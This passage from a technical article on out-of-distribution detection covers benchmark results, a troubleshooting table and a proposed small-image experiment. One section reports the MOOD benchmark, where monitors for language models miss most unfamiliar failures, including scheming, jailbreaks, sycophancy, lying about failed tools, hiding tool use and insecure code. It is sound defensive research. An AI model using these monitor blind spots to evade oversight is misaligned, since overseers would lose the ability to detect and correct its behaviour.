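| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 95.1% | 0.782 | 0.957 | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 95.1% | 0.711 | 0.902 | 76.2% |
| CIDER | 0.907 | 0.947 | – | 0.690 | 0.922 | – |
| Adversarial reciprocal points | 0.874 | 0.893 | 93.7% | 0.763 | 0.855 | 75.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 94.6% | – | – | – |

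No method did best on every dataset. ASH was among the best on ImageNet but did much worse than the simple softmax score on CIFAR-10. Methods that change training did best on the small datasets, while methods applied to an ordinary trained network did best on ImageNet.

The most informative comparison for compactness losses is between CIDER and nearest neighbours, because both score inputs by distance in feature space. CIDER raised the AUROC for far unknowns by about 0.02 on both datasets. For near unknowns, it made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the AUROC by 0.02 on ImageNet. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it was worse for both groups, though its results varied a lot between runs. This pattern could arise if the loss discards small differences between similar classes, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

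Outlier exposure, which trains on collected images as stand-ins for unknown inputs, helped most when the test unknowns resembled the stand-ins. On CIFAR-100, it had the best AUROC on near unknowns, 0.883, compared with 0.803 for the softmax score. One of the near test sets came from the same source as the stand-ins but contained different classes. On far unknowns, outlier exposure reached 0.814, behind several methods that used no stand-ins.

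Most training methods reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point, but a few reduce it by far more. On CIFAR-100, adversarial reciprocal points reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 70.7% and also lowered the far AUROC from 0.778 to 0.737. UDG, which trains on unlabelled images, reduced accuracy on the 200 ImageNet classes from 86.4% to 68.1%.

Better general training helped here too. Training on randomly mixed and distorted images raised ASH's AUROC on near unknowns for ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, the best of all, and also improved accuracy. A simple classifier on features from DINOv2 beat a fully supervised network of the same size on both near and far unknowns. As with other pretrained models, this result calls for caution because DINOv2 may have learned from images of the unknown classes.

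None of the methods penalises an estimate of V, so these results don't directly test Turner's proposal, but they provide a baseline it would have to beat.

### Monitors for language models

Overgeneralisation also affects classifiers that check the behaviour of language models. A guard model estimates the probability that a conversation between a user and an AI assistant is unsafe. Like the cat and dog classifier, it has only two classes, so it may confidently label an unfamiliar kind of failure "safe".

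Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD to test monitors on unfamiliar failures. Commercial guard models have already trained on many known failures, so the researchers trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that it excluded. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged.

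They also combined the guard model with two detectors of unfamiliar text. One uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, the spread-adjusted distance mentioned earlier for autoencoders, and applies it to the guard model's internal values, measuring from the centre of the safe training conversations. These are the results for a model with nine billion parameters:

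| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
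| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors, but this average includes the familiar failures in the first row. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Even with both detectors, the monitor misses most unfamiliar failures, including nearly all of those involving tools or code.

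Adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard model also raises the rate of false alarms on harmless but unusual text. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall. This worked because the researchers knew which kind of harmless text to add, and other unusual kinds could still cause false alarms.

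None of the tested methods trains with a volume or compactness penalty. Mahalanobis distance comes closest, because its threshold encloses the safe conversations in an ellipsoid. However, Feng and colleagues fit this ellipsoid after training the guard model, and no loss includes its volume. MOOD is therefore evidence that monitors overgeneralise and that a bounded region can help, but it does not test whether penalising the region's size during training would help.

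In a two-dimensional plot of the guard model's internal values, conversations similar to the training data lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Several kinds of unfamiliar failure lay along the same line, and the Mahalanobis detector added least for these. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network drops distinctions that its training data do not require. This is feature collapse again, and a penalty that produces a smaller region in the same internal space would not undo it.

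### Diagnosing a failed test

Comparing results across the groups of test inputs often narrows down what went wrong. The causes below are the first to check, and a network may have more than one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The network rejects almost everything, including known images | λ2 is too large, or the plain logarithm rewards an empty region | Lower λ2, add a floor to the logarithm, and introduce the penalty after the network has learned the known classes |
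| It rejects noise but accepts other datasets and sibling classes | Almost all of the reference measure is static | Measure V over plausible images, and add varied stand-ins that resemble the known classes |
| Overall coverage is high, but the network rejects rare subgroups | Their examples are too sparse to outweigh the penalty | Measure coverage for each group, collect more examples, and set a minimum coverage for each |
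| Estimated V falls, but the network rejects no more test unknowns | The estimate misses part of the region, or the network has stretched or collapsed its features | Use a second estimate, freeze the features, and count accepted images in a fixed collection |
| It rejects unknowns like the stand-ins but accepts other kinds | The network has learned a shortcut that identifies the stand-ins | Leave out one source at a time, and add sources that differ from one another |
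| It rejects known classes in new styles or conditions | The region fits the circumstances of the training data too closely | Add harmless variations to training, and include them when measuring coverage |

The second and fifth rows can look alike if noise was the only stand-in for unseen inputs during training. Adding one set of photographs to the training data and testing on another distinguishes the two cases. If the network then rejects only photographs similar to those added, the problem is the shortcut.

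### The missing experiment

Turner suggested an experiment with an input space small enough to count every input, but no results from it appear to have been published. The most similar tests use classifiers trained on noise, such as the network-traffic test in which Steinwart and colleagues could only sample the input space.

Black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels would suit the purpose because there are only 65,536 of them, so a program can run a small network on every one at each update and calculate V exactly, using soft acceptance for the gradient. The classes can also have exact definitions. A "horizontal" image could be a complete black row on a white background with up to two pixels flipped anywhere. There are 4 rows and 137 ways to flip at most two of the 16 pixels, which makes 548 images. Complete columns give another 548 "vertical" images, and diagonals that wrap around the edges,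 all sloping the same way, give 548 more. No image belongs to two classes.

The horizontal and vertical images are the known classes, the diagonals are the sibling unknowns, and the remaining 63,892 images act as noise. The developer trains on 100 images from each known class, uses 400 of the remaining known images to choose the settings and thresholds, and keeps the last 496 for the test. Three networks with the same architecture and starting weights then compete:

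1. An ordinary network, with its training tuned as carefully as the strong baseline, which accepts images by their highest raw class score.
2. A network with an "unknown" output and a penalty on the exact V.
3. A network with an "unknown" output and random images labelled "unknown", but no exact count.

Comparing the second and third networks would show whether calculating V exactly has any advantage over using a noise class. The developer should try several values of λ1 and λ2, repeat each run from about ten random starts, and use each of the three line directions in turn as the unknown class. The main result is the share of sibling unknowns that each network accepts when it accepts 95% of the known images.

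| Accepted region | V |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1 |
| All three kinds of line | 0.0251 |
| Only the two known classes | 0.0167 |
| Only the 200 training images | 0.0031 |

These volumes show how hard the test is. With λ2 = 1 and no transform, rejecting all the noise lowers the loss by 0.975, and rejecting every diagonal as well lowers it by only a further 0.008. Misclassifying a single training image adds 0.005 to the error rate. The penalty therefore rewards rejecting noise far more than rejecting siblings, as with the static and the foxes. Memorising the training images, which is the opposite danger, gives an even smaller V (last row).

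If the penalised network accepted fewer diagonals than the ordinary one at the same coverage, this would be the first direct evidence for Turner's idea. It would not show whether the effect also occurs with photographs, where V has to be estimated. A negative result would be more informative about the objective itself, because errors in estimating V could not explain it.
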